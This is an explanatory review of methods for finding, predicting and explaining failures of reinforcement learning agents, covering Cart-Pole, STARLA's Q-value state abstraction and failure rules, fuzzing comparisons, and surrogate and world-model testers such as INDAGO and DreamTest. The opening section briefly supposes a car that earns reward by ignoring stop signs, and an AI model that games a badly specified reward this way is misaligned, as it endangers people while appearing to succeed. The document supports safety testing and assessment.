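# Explaining reinforcement learning failures to guide safety assessment and retraining

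## Failures of trained agents and the purpose of explaining them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. It suits problems where the goal is obvious but the way to reach it is not (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). Robot control and automated driving are common examples. An agent can collect plenty of reward and still behave dangerously in some situations. For example, a car rewarded for arriving sooner may ignore stop signs. Research on explaining such failures aims to show engineers when and why they happen, precisely enough for the engineers to act on the explanation.

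### How an agent learns, and the Cart-Pole task

At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, called the reward. The agent learns only from this reward and is not told which action was correct, as it would be in supervised learning. Its policy is the learned mapping from observations to actions. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network represents the policy, so a person cannot simply read it. An episode is one run from a start state to an end state, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward per episode.

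Many agents work through Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s and following its policy afterwards. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard rule for learning these estimates:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The update moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards the reward plus the best value the agent expects from the next state, weighted by γ. This factor, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. After training, the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value.

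Researchers have tested many of these methods on Cart-Pole, a small task in which the agent pushes a cart along a short track to keep a pole hinged on top of it upright. The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page, part of the documentation for a widely used library of practice environments, gives the details. The state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. At each step, the agent pushes the cart left or right and earns a reward of 1. The episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or time runs out after 200 steps (500 in the newer version).

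All four numbers start at random values between −0.05 and 0.05. These starting values are the configuration, the settings that determine how an episode begins. In other tasks, the configuration might be a road shape or a parking layout.

Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* page shows a typical first observation, roughly 0.012, −0.010, 0.023 and 0.015. The cart is slightly right of centre and drifting left, and the pole leans a little over one degree to the right and is tipping further. A sensible agent pushes right to bring the cart back under the pole, and receives a reward of 1. It then makes similar decisions a few hundred times.

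### Failure, reward fault, cause and hazard

A failure is an episode that breaks a stated safety requirement, whatever reward it earned. A reward fault is an episode whose total reward falls below a set threshold, whether or not anything unsafe happened. The distinction comes from Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, who call the first kind a functional fault. For Cart-Pole they treat crossing the edge of the track as unsafe, because it could cause damage, and a fallen pole as a normal way for an episode to end. With a limit of 200 steps and a threshold of, say, 70, the two notions come apart like this:

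| What happens | Total reward | Failure? | Reward fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole stays up for 200 steps, cart stays on the track | 200 | No | No |
| Pole stays up, cart crosses the edge at step 190 | 190 | Yes | No |
| Pole falls at step 40, cart near the centre | 40 | No | Yes |
| Cart crosses the edge at step 40 | 40 | Yes | Yes |

The episode worth 190 is the awkward one. By reward it is nearly perfect, and it ends with the cart off the track.

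Such episodes can be common. The agent that Zolfagharian and colleagues trained earned an average reward of 124 out of 200, and random samples of 5,441 test episodes contained 1,789 failures on average, about a third. The agent was mediocre, the task was a toy problem, and the standard reward adds no penalty for leaving the track. The researchers expect far fewer failures in real systems, so this rate is not a good estimate of how often those systems fail.

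Papers differ in what they count as a failure. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) also uses Cart-Pole but counts a fallen pole as unsafe too. In the parking task in *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a car fails if it hits something or never reaches its slot. Failure rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when the task has the same name.

Whether an agent fails in a given situation can also depend on the version of the agent. Xu and colleagues took 4,547 parking configurations with outcomes recorded during training and reran them with the finished agent. Of these, 71 that had failed during training now passed, and 20 that had passed now failed.

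The failure is only what happened. Its cause may lie in several places. Suppose the cart drifts right for 190 steps and leaves the track with its pole upright:

- The policy may be at fault: near the edge, the network gives pushing right a higher Q-value than pushing left when the left push would have saved the episode.
- The reward may be at fault. Crossing the edge costs the agent only the points it would have earned afterwards, exactly as a fallen pole does, so nothing in training marks the edge as worse.
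- The training situations may be at fault. Every episode starts near the centre, and the agent meets a fast cart close to the edge only if its own earlier actions take it there.
- The code may be at fault, for instance if a programmer gave the position the wrong sign.

These can all be true at once, and they need different repairs. More training near the edge may achieve little if the reward is wrong. Correcting the program does not rule out failure either, because, as Zolfagharian and colleagues point out, an agent with an imperfect policy can fail even when its code has no errors.

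A hazard is the harm that could follow from a failure. When a simulated cart leaves its track, the episode ends and nothing breaks. On a laboratory bench, the same failure could wreck the cart or injure someone whose hand is at the end of the track. The policy and the failure are the same in each case, but the hazard depends on where people use the agent. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez cite a general definition of safety as the control of recognised hazards to reach an acceptable level of risk. Engineers cannot identify these hazards from a list of failing episodes alone, so they also need a hazard analysis of the intended use.

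### Readable rules and how to score them

Many explanations of failure are decision trees, which use a series of yes-or-no questions to reach a prediction. In a made-up tree for Cart-Pole, the first question might be whether the cart is more than 1.8 units right of centre. If it is, the next question is whether the pole leans right by more than 6 degrees, and if it does, the tree predicts failure. Each path from the first question to a prediction is a rule that a person can read. The learning algorithm builds the tree from episodes labelled as failed or passed, choosing at each point the question that best separates the two groups.

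A random forest trains many such trees, each on a random part of the data, and pools their votes. It is usually more accurate than a single tree, but a person cannot follow hundreds of trees at once. So for their testing tool, STARLA, Zolfagharian and colleagues used a forest to make predictions and single trees to obtain rules.

Precision and recall measure how good a rule is. Precision is the share of flagged episodes that fail, and recall is the share of all failures that the rule flags. If 50 of 1,000 episodes fail, and a rule flags 40 episodes of which 30 fail, its precision is 30/40, or 75%, and its recall is 30/50, or 60%. Accuracy is a poor substitute when failures are rare. The finished parking agent of Xu and colleagues fails in about 1.4% of configurations, so a predictor that always answered "pass" would be right about 98.6% of the time but find no failures.

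Precision also depends on how common failures are in the test data. Suppose a rule catches 99% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of passing episodes. On a set with equal numbers of each, its precision is 99%. If only 1.4% of episodes fail, its precision drops to about 58%, because passing episodes far outnumber failures and 1% of them are still flagged.

### Two decisions that average reward cannot settle

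An explanation of an agent's failures should help people decide whether to deploy the agent and which situations to retrain it on. To decide on deployment, they need to know in which situations the agent fails, how often those will arise in the intended use, and what harm could follow. Zolfagharian and colleagues name both purposes for their rules, and Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, had already proposed using the failures they found to estimate risk and to train the agent further. With the made-up rule above, an operator could check whether the cart will ever get that close to the edge with its pole leaning outwards, and a developer could start training episodes in that situation.

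Developers mostly judge agents by average reward, which is a poor basis for deciding whether to deploy them. If a share p of episodes fail and each failure reduces the episode's reward by c points, failures lower the average by p × c. For a well-trained agent, p is small, and c is also small when the failure comes late in the episode. For the car that skips stop signs, c is negative, so its failures raise the average.

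König and colleagues tested this on the 500-step version of Cart-Pole. They tried to prove that six policies with average returns of at least 490 were each safe for 200 steps from every permitted start, and failed for all six. Their method is cautious, so a missing proof does not show that a policy is unsafe, but for two of the six they found episodes that broke the requirement. One of those two failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starts. Failures that rare lower the average return by at most 0.00006 points, and a test of 1,000 episodes has only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of revealing any. Under their definition, every violation also stops the reward, so a badly designed reward does not explain these failures.

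A failure rate of 12 in 100 million does not matter for a toy cart, but it might for a car. Uesato and colleagues imagine a company for which one at-fault accident outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving, so any failure rate above one in 100 million miles makes the car not worth deploying. They also showed how easily testers miss much more frequent failures. One of their simulated humanoids fell about once in 110,000 episodes, and finding a single fall with 95% confidence by random testing would have taken over 300,000 episodes, more than the agent's whole training. When they compared 50 versions of the agent by random testing, 36 never failed, which left no basis for choosing among those 36 and created what they call a "false sense of safety".

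Improving an agent's task performance does not by itself make it safe. In the Safety Ant simulation reported in *CORE-RL* (2026), all but one of the agents looked satisfactory when judged on task performance alone, but the one agent that passed on safety alone had been trained with an explicit safety constraint. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) finds that, among Cart-Pole episodes with equal returns, the share that are unsafe differs between training methods, even near the maximum return of 500.

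The average is even less useful for retraining, because it merges every configuration into one number and so cannot show which ones cause failures. The reward of each episode helps less than one would hope. Low reward often accompanies failure in weak agents, but Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, note that all successful Cart-Pole tests earn exactly the same reward, so a narrow escape looks the same as an easy run. Picking the configurations that look hardest is a reasonable start, though Lin et al. cite earlier work in which an agent managed a difficult task and then failed an easier one.

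The cases that most need attention may barely affect the average. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) reports results for high-risk cases separately for this reason. It describes a policy that relies on a middling action that works for common cases, while avoiding the correct high-stakes decision. Further training on average reward would do little to change such a policy.

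Researchers have looked for something more useful in five ways. Some learn readable rules from failing episodes, and others train models that predict failure before or during a run. A third group expresses the policy, or the limits on what it may do, as readable rules. A fourth looks for the moments in an episode when a different action would have changed the outcome, and retrains from there. A fifth traces failures back to their causes in training. Researchers disagree on four questions: whether the failures that testers find show how safe an agent is, whether retraining on those failures removes them, whether the explanations help the people who receive them, and whether any of this work applies to agents built on language models.

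## Describing failures with rules learned from failing episodes

A failure rule summarizes failing episodes as a readable condition under which the agent tends to fail. Without one, a tester with two thousand failing episodes would struggle to see when the agent fails, because each episode is a long list of numbers and many are nearly identical.

STARLA, a tool that Zolfagharian and colleagues built to test agents trained by deep Q-learning, samples episodes, learns what the failing ones have in common, and searches for more of them. It then reruns the episodes it finds to check that they fail, and learns rules from those that do. Random runs of a good agent mostly pass, so searching for likely failures gives the rule learner more failing episodes to learn from.

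### Grouping states by Q-value

Raw states are poor material for rules because almost no state occurs twice. The Cart-Pole data held about 250,000 different states. STARLA therefore uses state abstraction, which means that it treats many concrete states as one abstract state. Two states belong together if the agent gives each action roughly the same Q-value in both:

φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) if and only if ⌈Q(s₁, a) / d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a) / d⌉ for every action a

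Here φ(s) is the abstract state of s, the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number, and d is the width of the buckets that divide the Q-values. With d = 1, a state in which the agent values pushing left at 40.3 and pushing right at 41.7 falls in buckets 41 and 42. A second state with values 40.9 and 41.2 falls in the same buckets, so it counts as the same abstract state. A third state with values 41.1 and 41.7 falls in bucket 42 for both actions, so it counts as a different one.

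Grouping states into buckets ensures that if state A matches B and B matches C, then A also matches C. Grouping states whose Q-values differ by less than some tolerance would be simpler, but A and C could then be too far apart to match.

The method uses Q-values because they reflect how the agent perceives its situation. If the agent expects each action to bring the same future reward in one state as in another, it does not distinguish between the two states, however different they look to a person. The method also needs no list of physical features, which helps when the state is a camera image.

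Zolfagharian and colleagues add that the agent takes the same action in all states of a group. This is true if the states have exactly equal Q-values, but sorting Q-values into buckets does not guarantee it. With d = 1, a state with Q-values of 41.1 for left and 41.7 for right shares a group with a state with 41.8 for left and 41.2 for right, yet the agent pushes right in the first state and left in the second.

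### Predicting failure from the states an episode visits

After grouping, each episode becomes a list of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each abstract state it visits and a 0 for each one it doesn't. A random forest trained on these lists estimates the probability that an episode fails.

For Cart-Pole, Zolfagharian and colleagues trained and tested the forest on 2,111 episodes, of which 733 failed. They took 1,500 from random runs of the finished agent and 611 from its training. Because early training episodes come from outdated versions of the agent, they favored later ones, making each episode's chance of selection proportional to its position in the training sequence.

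The second task was Mountain Car, in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to climb the hill on the right. The researchers counted leaving the track on the left as a failure. Accuracy on held-out Cart-Pole episodes depended heavily on d:

| Bucket width d | Abstract states | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 195,073 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 15,206 | 92% |
| 1 | 1,035 | 97% |
| 5 | 134 | 84% |
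| 10 | 48 | 79% |
| 100 | 4 | 77% |

If the buckets are very narrow, nearly every state forms its own group and the forest finds no recurring patterns. Its accuracy is then 63%, about what it would get by always predicting "pass", since 65% of the sampled episodes passed. If the buckets are very wide, safe and dangerous states end up in the same group. The best width lies in between, and testers have to find it by trial and error.

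The appropriate bucket width, d, also differs greatly between tasks. On Mountain Car, accuracy stayed at 99% for every width tried from 0.5 to 1,000, and the researchers chose 500, which is strangely large for a task in which the average episode earns −125. Even at a width of 10,000, nine abstract states remained. If the Q-values for each of the three actions fell into at most two buckets, there could be only eight states, so some of the agent's Q-values must lie more than 10,000 apart. Such values can hardly be good estimates of reward. They can still separate one situation from another, but they give a tester no natural scale for choosing d.

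### Searching for more failures

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, combines and alters the better ones, and repeats this over several generations. In STARLA the candidates are episodes. The search starts from random runs of the agent (1,500 for Cart-Pole), lasts at most ten generations, and favours episodes that score low on any of these measures:

- Total reward, an imperfect sign of danger.
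- One minus the forest's estimate of the failure probability. This picks up dangerous episodes that earn plenty of reward, such as a car driving too fast to control.
- The agent's certainty, which is the gap between the probability of the chosen action and that of the runner-up, averaged over the episode. Where the gap is small, a slight change can tip the agent into a different action.

The search keeps every episode that passes the threshold for at least one of reward, failure probability and certainty, rather than looking for a compromise among the three. For Cart-Pole, the thresholds were a reward of 70, a failure probability of 95% and a certainty of 0.04.

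STARLA creates new episodes in two ways. Crossover picks a step in one episode, finds another episode that passes through the same abstract state, and swaps their endings. For example, it can join the start of an episode where the cart wobbles near the centre to the end of one where the cart runs off the track, if both pass through the same abstract state. This requires no simulation, but the result is only a guess about what the agent would do. Mutation changes one state slightly, for instance by nudging the cart's position or the pole's angle, and runs the agent from there. That takes simulator time, so STARLA does it rarely, about 128 times per Cart-Pole search.

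Because episodes built by crossover may not match what the agent would actually do, STARLA reruns the final ones with the real agent and keeps those that fail. If the agent chooses a different action than the constructed episode contains, the tool shows it the state from that episode instead of the simulator's current state. If the agent still chooses differently, the tool discards the episode. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) points out that STARLA checks validity only at this last stage, which may hurt the search.

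The substitution also weakens the confirmation. Zolfagharian and colleagues defend it by comparing it to an imprecise sensor, and report that in 94% of the Cart-Pole deviations the two states had a cosine distance below 0.25. Cosine distance measures the difference in direction between two lists of numbers, regardless of their size. A cart 1.2 units from the centre and a cart at the edge, 2.4 units out, have a cosine distance of zero if the other three numbers in the state also double. A distance of 0.25 allows an angle of about 41 degrees between the two lists. Some of the confirmed failures may therefore occur only if the agent badly misreads its position.

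### How many failures the search found

Zolfagharian and colleagues ran STARLA 20 times on each task and compared it with random testing on the same number of executed episodes. They counted this budget in two ways. The first assumes that another organisation supplies the starting episodes, so these don't count toward the budget. The second assumes that the tester has to run them, so they count toward the budget and the failures among them count as found.

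| Task | Starting episodes | Budget | Failures, STARLA | Failures, random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | free | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 |
| Cart-Pole | counted | 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 |
| Mountain Car | free | 2,948 | 466 | 390 |
| Mountain Car | counted | 4,448 | 657 | 591 |

The differences are statistically significant, but the gain shrinks from 32% to 25% on Cart-Pole and from 19% to 11% on Mountain Car when the starting episodes are included. On Cart-Pole, the search selected 5,313 episodes per run as promising, but fewer than half of them turned out to be failures.

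The budget does not count computing time. One Cart-Pole search took 89 minutes on average, long enough for a random tester to run a great many quick simulations. Zolfagharian and colleagues concede that random testing might do better where simulation is fast. They expect the search to be more useful in realistic simulators, where each episode takes a lot of computation.

It is less clear whether this would also be useful for a better agent. The Cart-Pole agent failed so often that the forest had hundreds of failures to learn from. If only 1 run in 100 failed, 1,500 random runs would produce about 15 failures, and the rest would have to come from training, when the agent behaved differently. The forest's accuracy on Cart-Pole already dropped when it had fewer than 670 episodes of any kind.

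### Rule R1 and its translation

To obtain readable rules, Zolfagharian and colleagues trained single decision trees on the failing episodes that STARLA had found and an equal number of passing episodes from random runs. On Cart-Pole, the rules had a median precision of 98.75%, a median recall of 98.90%, and a median F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 98.85%. On Mountain Car, the median F1 score was 94.75%.

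One of the Cart-Pole rules, R1, reads:

not S₅ and S₁₂ and S₂₃

Rule R1 flags an episode that visits abstract states S₁₂ and S₂₃ and never visits S₅. An engineer can't use the rule in this form, because each abstract state is only a pair of Q-value buckets. To express it in physical terms, the researchers collected every concrete state in S₁₂ or S₂₃ from the failing episodes that match R1. Those episodes never visit S₅, so the researchers took its concrete states from the whole data set. They then examined the distributions of position, velocity, angle and angular velocity in each group and used the medians as typical values.

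In S₁₂ and S₂₃ the cart is close to the right edge and the pole leans strongly to the right. The agent can only keep the pole up by pushing right, which takes the cart over the edge. In S₅ the cart is also right of centre, but it is further from the edge and the pole leans less, so the agent can still recover. R1 therefore describes a cart that runs out of track while catching a falling pole, without having passed through S₅, where it could have recovered.

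An operator can act on this, for example by using a longer track or keeping the cart near the centre. The typical picture is also reasonably trustworthy, since Zolfagharian and colleagues found that the physical states varied little within each abstract state used in the rules.

The rule is less informative about what the agent should have done. S₁₂ and S₂₃ occur in the last moments before the failure, probably after the choice that mattered. Unsurprisingly, a cart at the edge with its pole falling outwards tends to leave the track, so part of the rule's high score comes from describing the accident itself.

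Ignoring order can also make the rules miss failures. Suppose one cart passes through S₅, then S₁₂ and S₂₃, and crosses the edge. Another gets into trouble in S₁₂ and S₂₃ and then recovers into S₅. Both episodes contain the same three abstract states, so R1 flags neither and misses the first cart's failure. The researchers tried encoding the sequence of abstract states for the forest, but accuracy rose only slightly and they judged the gain not worth the complexity. Their result covers two simple tasks, and ignoring order could reduce accuracy more in a task where the same events are harmless in one order and dangerous in another.

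A rule also cannot include abstract states that were missing from the list it was learned from. In Cart-Pole test runs, Zolfagharian and colleagues found on average 209 abstract states that were not among the original 1,035. The abstract states are specific to one version of the agent. Retraining changes the agent's Q-values, and S₁₂ may then cover different situations or none, so a developer would have to learn the rules again before checking whether the old failure was gone.

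### What 98.75% precision means when failures are rare

The trees learned from data in which half the episodes failed, and their scores come from the same balanced data. In use, failures should be much rarer, which lowers precision. If a share p of episodes fail, the rule catches a share r of the failures, and it wrongly flags a share f of the passing episodes, then

precision = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

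On balanced data, p is one half and the formula for precision reduces to r / (r + f). With r = 0.989 and a precision of 0.9875, f is 0.989 × 0.0125 / 0.9875, or about 0.0125, so the rules wrongly flag roughly one passing episode in 80.

Now suppose that 1 episode in 100 fails and that r and f stay the same. Of 10,000 episodes, 100 fail, and the rules flag about 99 of them. They also flag about 124 of the 9,900 that pass, so precision is 99 out of 223, or about 44%. The same calculation gives 97% for the Cart-Pole agent, which fails in about a third of its episodes, and 7% for an agent that fails in 1 episode in 1,000.

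A rule can be useful for choosing retraining situations even if only 44% of the episodes it flags end in failure, because a flagged episode is still 44 times as likely to fail as an average one. But someone deciding on deployment who took the rule as a description of when the agent fails would be wrong about most of the flagged episodes.

Even these figures assume that the false-alarm rate holds outside the test data, and there are two reasons to doubt that. First, all the failing episodes came from the genetic search and all the passing ones from random runs, so a tree could score well partly by detecting which episodes the search had spliced together. Second, the scores come from cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a tree on most of the data and tests it on the rest, holding out a different part each time. Crossover produces families of episodes that share long stretches, so unless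 the split keeps each family together, some test episodes will closely resemble training episodes. A fairer test would score the rules on fresh random runs at the agent's natural failure rate.

Zolfagharian and colleagues write that such a description of failures is necessary information for risk analysis, but that the rules are not sufficient for evaluating the risk. They propose retraining the agent on the episodes found, with the rules as a guide, and studying how engineers use the rules, but they report neither. In his thesis, *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring*, Zolfagharian (2024) pairs STARLA with a run-time monitor called SMARLA, on the grounds that no testing method can find every violation in advance.

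### Whether guided search beats random testing

Rules can describe only the failures that a search finds, so it matters whether guided searches work as well as their inventors report. There is little independent evidence about STARLA. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) leaves STARLA out of its comparison because the method works only for deep Q-learning agents and needs access to their internals. Lin and colleagues also call it a white-box method, meaning one that needs such access, whereas Zolfagharian and colleagues classify it as needing only the training data. In practice it needs the Q-value of every action in every state, which a supplier may not want to share.

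Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) present MDPFuzz, a rival tool that uses fuzzing, which means generating and altering large numbers of test inputs to provoke failures. MDPFuzz alters only the start of an episode and treats the agent as a closed box. It keeps a pool of starting states and prefers those where a small change makes a large difference to the total reward. After each run, it adds the altered start to the pool if the reward fell or if the sequence of states looks unfamiliar, as measured by a statistical model of the sequences seen so far. The idea is that new behaviour will reveal new failures. In 12-hour runs on five models, Pang and colleagues found 598 sequences that ended in a crash.

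Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, checked this work and found serious errors in its code. In one task, the program stored the final states of episodes in its pool instead of the starting states. In another, about one in five alterations changed nothing. Mazouni and Gotlieb repaired the code and compared MDPFuzz with a simpler fuzzer guided by reward but not by unfamiliarity. The simpler fuzzer found more failures in three of the four original tasks.

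They then rewrote both tools from scratch and added random testing, which the original evaluation had lacked. With 5,000 tests per run, both fuzzers beat random testing in six of seven tasks, including Cart-Pole. The simpler fuzzer always did at least as well as MDPFuzz, and it found 175% more failures in an aircraft collision-avoidance task. In most tasks, MDPFuzz also spent more time measuring unfamiliarity than testing the agent. These results suggest that using reward to guide the search was worthwhile, but that adding MDPFuzz's measure of unfamiliarity was not.

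The exception was Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft must land safely and the agent fails in about 0.5% of cases. All three methods did equally well on it. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspected that the failures were spread evenly, which would give a search no pattern to follow, but 4 million test points showed clear clusters. They did not explain the tie. This is only one task, but it had by far the rarest failures of the seven, and testers most need a guided search when failures are rare. On two of the tasks that Xu and colleagues used, parking and a simulated toy car, MDPFuzz and random testing both found fewer than one new failure.

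In a larger comparison, *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) gave each method equal time rather than an equal number of tests. They ran five fuzzers and random testing for 12 hours each on three tasks. STARLA was not included, and they used the updated version of MDPFuzz that followed the replication. MDPFuzz found the most crashes on all three tasks. On Mountain Car it found only slightly more than random testing, 5,861 against 5,731, and on a walking robot it found 11,945 against 8,026. Random testing came second on both, ahead of the other four fuzzers, because it spends no time on calculation. On CARLA, a detailed driving simulator, MDPFuzz found 291 crashes and random testing 157, though the MDPFuzz count varied a great deal between runs. This fits the expectation of Zolfagharian and colleagues that guidance is worthwhile when simulation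 is slow.

Learning useful rules depends on the variety of failures as well as their number. Kang and colleagues grouped crashes on CARLA by how the car behaved, and found 2 groups among those from MDPFuzz and about 6 among those from random testing. The starting states that led to crashes also hardly overlapped between methods. A tree trained on one fuzzer's output could therefore describe that fuzzer's most common type of crash very accurately and miss the others. Another advantage of random testing is that failures appear in their natural proportions. A compromise is to sample more heavily where failures are likely, as Prior Random Testing does. *FairTest* (2026) reports that this method halves the effort needed to find a failure.

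### Failure rules for other agents

Most later work still learns from failures but no longer uses the Q-value groups. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes encounters between a self-driving car and other traffic by distance, relative speed and time to collision. The study altered test drives that had passed, recorded which encounters then led to failures, and trained a random forest for each scenario. In one scenario, failures occurred with the other vehicle up to 84 metres away. In another, they occurred even when the estimated time to collision was more than 30 seconds. Engineers can understand such conditions directly, and the results can correct the assumption that only close encounters are dangerous. However, someone must choose the right measurements beforehand, and those measurements will not reveal failures with other causes.

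Researchers have also begun to learn failure rules for agents built on language models, which have no Q-values to group. *Learn then Bet* (2026) reports a test on a coding agent that attempted 300 software repair tasks. A language model proposed conditions on observable events, such as tool errors and repeated actions, and the researchers expanded them into 5,356 candidates. They used 180 runs to select seven rules, any one of which raises an alarm, and kept the other 120 runs for evaluation. The rules count events early in a run or over a recent stretch of it, so they retain some of the timing information that STARLA discards. There were about 30 candidates for every run used to select the rules, so some will match the failures by chance, and these can be detected only on the held-out runs.

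*RIMRULE* (2026) collects runs in which a tool-using language agent gave a wrong answer or stopped after an error, and derives a candidate rule from each. It then removes duplicates and gives a compact set of rules to the agent itself as guidance while it works. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) starts from the policy instead of its failures. To expose the policy's weaknesses, it mines rules about which actions the agent takes or avoids.

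## Predicting failures before and during a run

Failure rules describe failures that have already happened, but testers and operators mostly have to act before a run has finished or even started. A tester has to choose which of many thousands of configurations to simulate, and an operator has to decide whether to stop the car now. A good prediction helps both of them directly. Even a good description may come too late, since a cart that meets STARLA's rule R1, for example, is already at the edge of the track with its pole falling outwards.

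A predictor can also use hundreds of measurements at once because it does not have to be readable, whereas a rule learner must discard whatever does not fit into a few conditions. Its predictions are easy to check by running the configuration or waiting for the episode to end. If an alarm is correct and early enough, the car can brake without anyone knowing why the policy was about to crash.

### Learning from the training log

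A surrogate is a learned model that predicts whether a configuration will lead to failure, using less compute than running the agent in it. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) use a tool called INDAGO to build a surrogate from the agent's training log. The agent fails in some of its thousands of training episodes, so the log already contains many configurations and their outcomes. Uesato and colleagues had earlier used the training history to select tests likely to reveal failures from a large random sample. INDAGO instead searches for configurations that the surrogate predicts are likely to cause failure.

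In the parking task, a configuration gives the target slot, the occupied slots, and the car's position and heading. INDAGO trains a small neural network to turn these values into a failure score between 0 and 1, giving extra weight to failures because they are rare. If the log holds too few failures even with this weighting, the network can instead learn to predict how close each episode came to failing.

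The search can start from a recorded failure. It tries several small changes, keeps the version with the highest score and repeats until time runs out. To choose a change, INDAGO can calculate how steeply the score rises with each setting and alter the one with the steepest rise. It runs the real agent only on the final configuration. In an example from Biagiola and Tonella, the agent failed on a layout early in training but no longer does, and turning the car to face away from its slot might make the agent fail again.

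In tests on a parking task, a simulated humanoid and a self-driving car, INDAGO found 50% more failures than the sampling method of Uesato and colleagues, and the failures were on average 78% more diverse. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) adds variety among the configurations as a second search goal.

Biagiola and Tonella acknowledge that the surrogate is only an approximation. The log may not cover enough situations, and an agent in training takes some random actions to explore, so a recorded failure may result from one unlucky action. They argue that a search can tolerate such errors because it needs only a rough direction.

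### Scoring imagined episodes

INDAGO learns only from how each episode started and ended. Xu and colleagues' tool, DreamTest, also uses the steps in between to train a world model, which predicts what happens next given a state and an action. DreamTest learns to predict the agent's actions too, so it can play out a whole episode without the simulator or the agent.

To score a configuration c, DreamTest imagines K episodes that start from it. At each step t of imagined episode k, the model estimates two numbers. One is dₖ,ₜ, the chance that the episode ends at this step if it has lasted until now. The other is yₖ,ₜ, the predicted chance that such an ending would be a failure. The score is

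s(c) = (1/K) Σₖ Σₜ Sₖ,ₜ₋₁ · dₖ,ₜ · yₖ,ₜ

where Sₖ,ₜ₋₁ is the chance that the episode is still running after step t − 1, found by multiplying together (1 − d) for all earlier steps. In words, DreamTest multiplies the chance of ending at each step by the chance that this ending is a failure, adds up the results, and averages over the imagined episodes.

For example, a hypothetical three-step episode might have ending chances of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 and failure predictions of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4. The episode ends at the first step with probability 0.1, at the second with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and at the third with the remaining 0.45. Its score is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.56.

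The weighting is needed because the model learns to predict failure only from the last step of each recorded episode, so its predictions for earlier steps mean little unless the episode has a real chance of ending there.

Xu and colleagues measured prediction by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as the threshold drops from flagging almost nothing to catching every failure. A random ranking would score the failure rate, which is 1.4% for parking. They also let each method propose 50 configurations and counted the novel failures, those that did not match one already in the log. The table compares DreamTest with the best rival surrogate on each measure.

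| Task | Prediction, DreamTest | Prediction, best rival | Novel failures in 50, DreamTest | Novel failures in 50, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 0.120 | 0.061 | 14.5 | 11.2 |
| Humanoid | 0.198 | 0.177 | 21.5 | 17.6 |
| DonkeyCar (self-driving toy car) | 0.422 | 0.304 | 12.2 | 6.8 |

The gains in prediction are 97%, 12% and 39%, and the gains in novel failures are 29%, 22% and 79%. Neither gain on Humanoid is statistically significant. This makes sense because a humanoid's starting posture largely determines whether it will fall, so imagining the rest of the episode adds less information. When Xu and colleagues kept the trained model but removed the imagined episodes, the prediction score barely changed on Humanoid but fell by more than half on DonkeyCar.

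Even the better scores are low in absolute terms. Average precision on parking is 12%, so most flagged configurations pass. When DreamTest simply ranked 3,000 new parking configurations and proposed the top 50, an average of 6.6 failed. That is about nine times as many as random choice would find at a failure rate of 1.4%, and good enough for deciding what to simulate next.

Xu and colleagues trained the model on extra failures, so a score of 0.3 does not mean a 30% chance of failure. They use only the order of the scores. Deciding whether to deploy the agent would require a separate estimate of how often it fails.

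### Stale labels

Because a surrogate learns from earlier versions of the agent, it can inherit outdated outcomes, which Xu and colleagues call stale labels. Earlier evaluations of these surrogates had treated the recorded outcomes as correct. The researchers' reruns with the finished agent covered all three tasks:

| Task | Configurations rerun | Failures that now passed | Passes that now failed | Failure rate, recorded and rerun |
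|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 71 | 20 | 2.6%, 1.4% |
| Humanoid | 10,658 | 439 | 406 | 7.0%, 6.6% |
| DonkeyCar | 5,162 | 227 | 291 | 11.5%, 12.8% |

Only 2% of the parking labels changed, but because failures are rare, the changes affected most of the recorded ones. At a failure rate of 2.6%, those configurations included fewer than 120 recorded failures, and about 60% of them no longer failed. The 20 new failures, which the log lists as passes, make up nearly a third of the configurations that now fail. A developer who retrained the parking agent on its recorded failures would therefore train mostly on situations it already handles and miss many of its actual failures.

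Improvement during training does not explain all of this. On Humanoid, labels changed almost equally often in both directions, and on DonkeyCar the finished agent did worse than the logged results. Some changes may come from chance, since the agent explores at random during training and the researchers ran each configuration only once. Others may come from the agent unlearning cases it used to handle.

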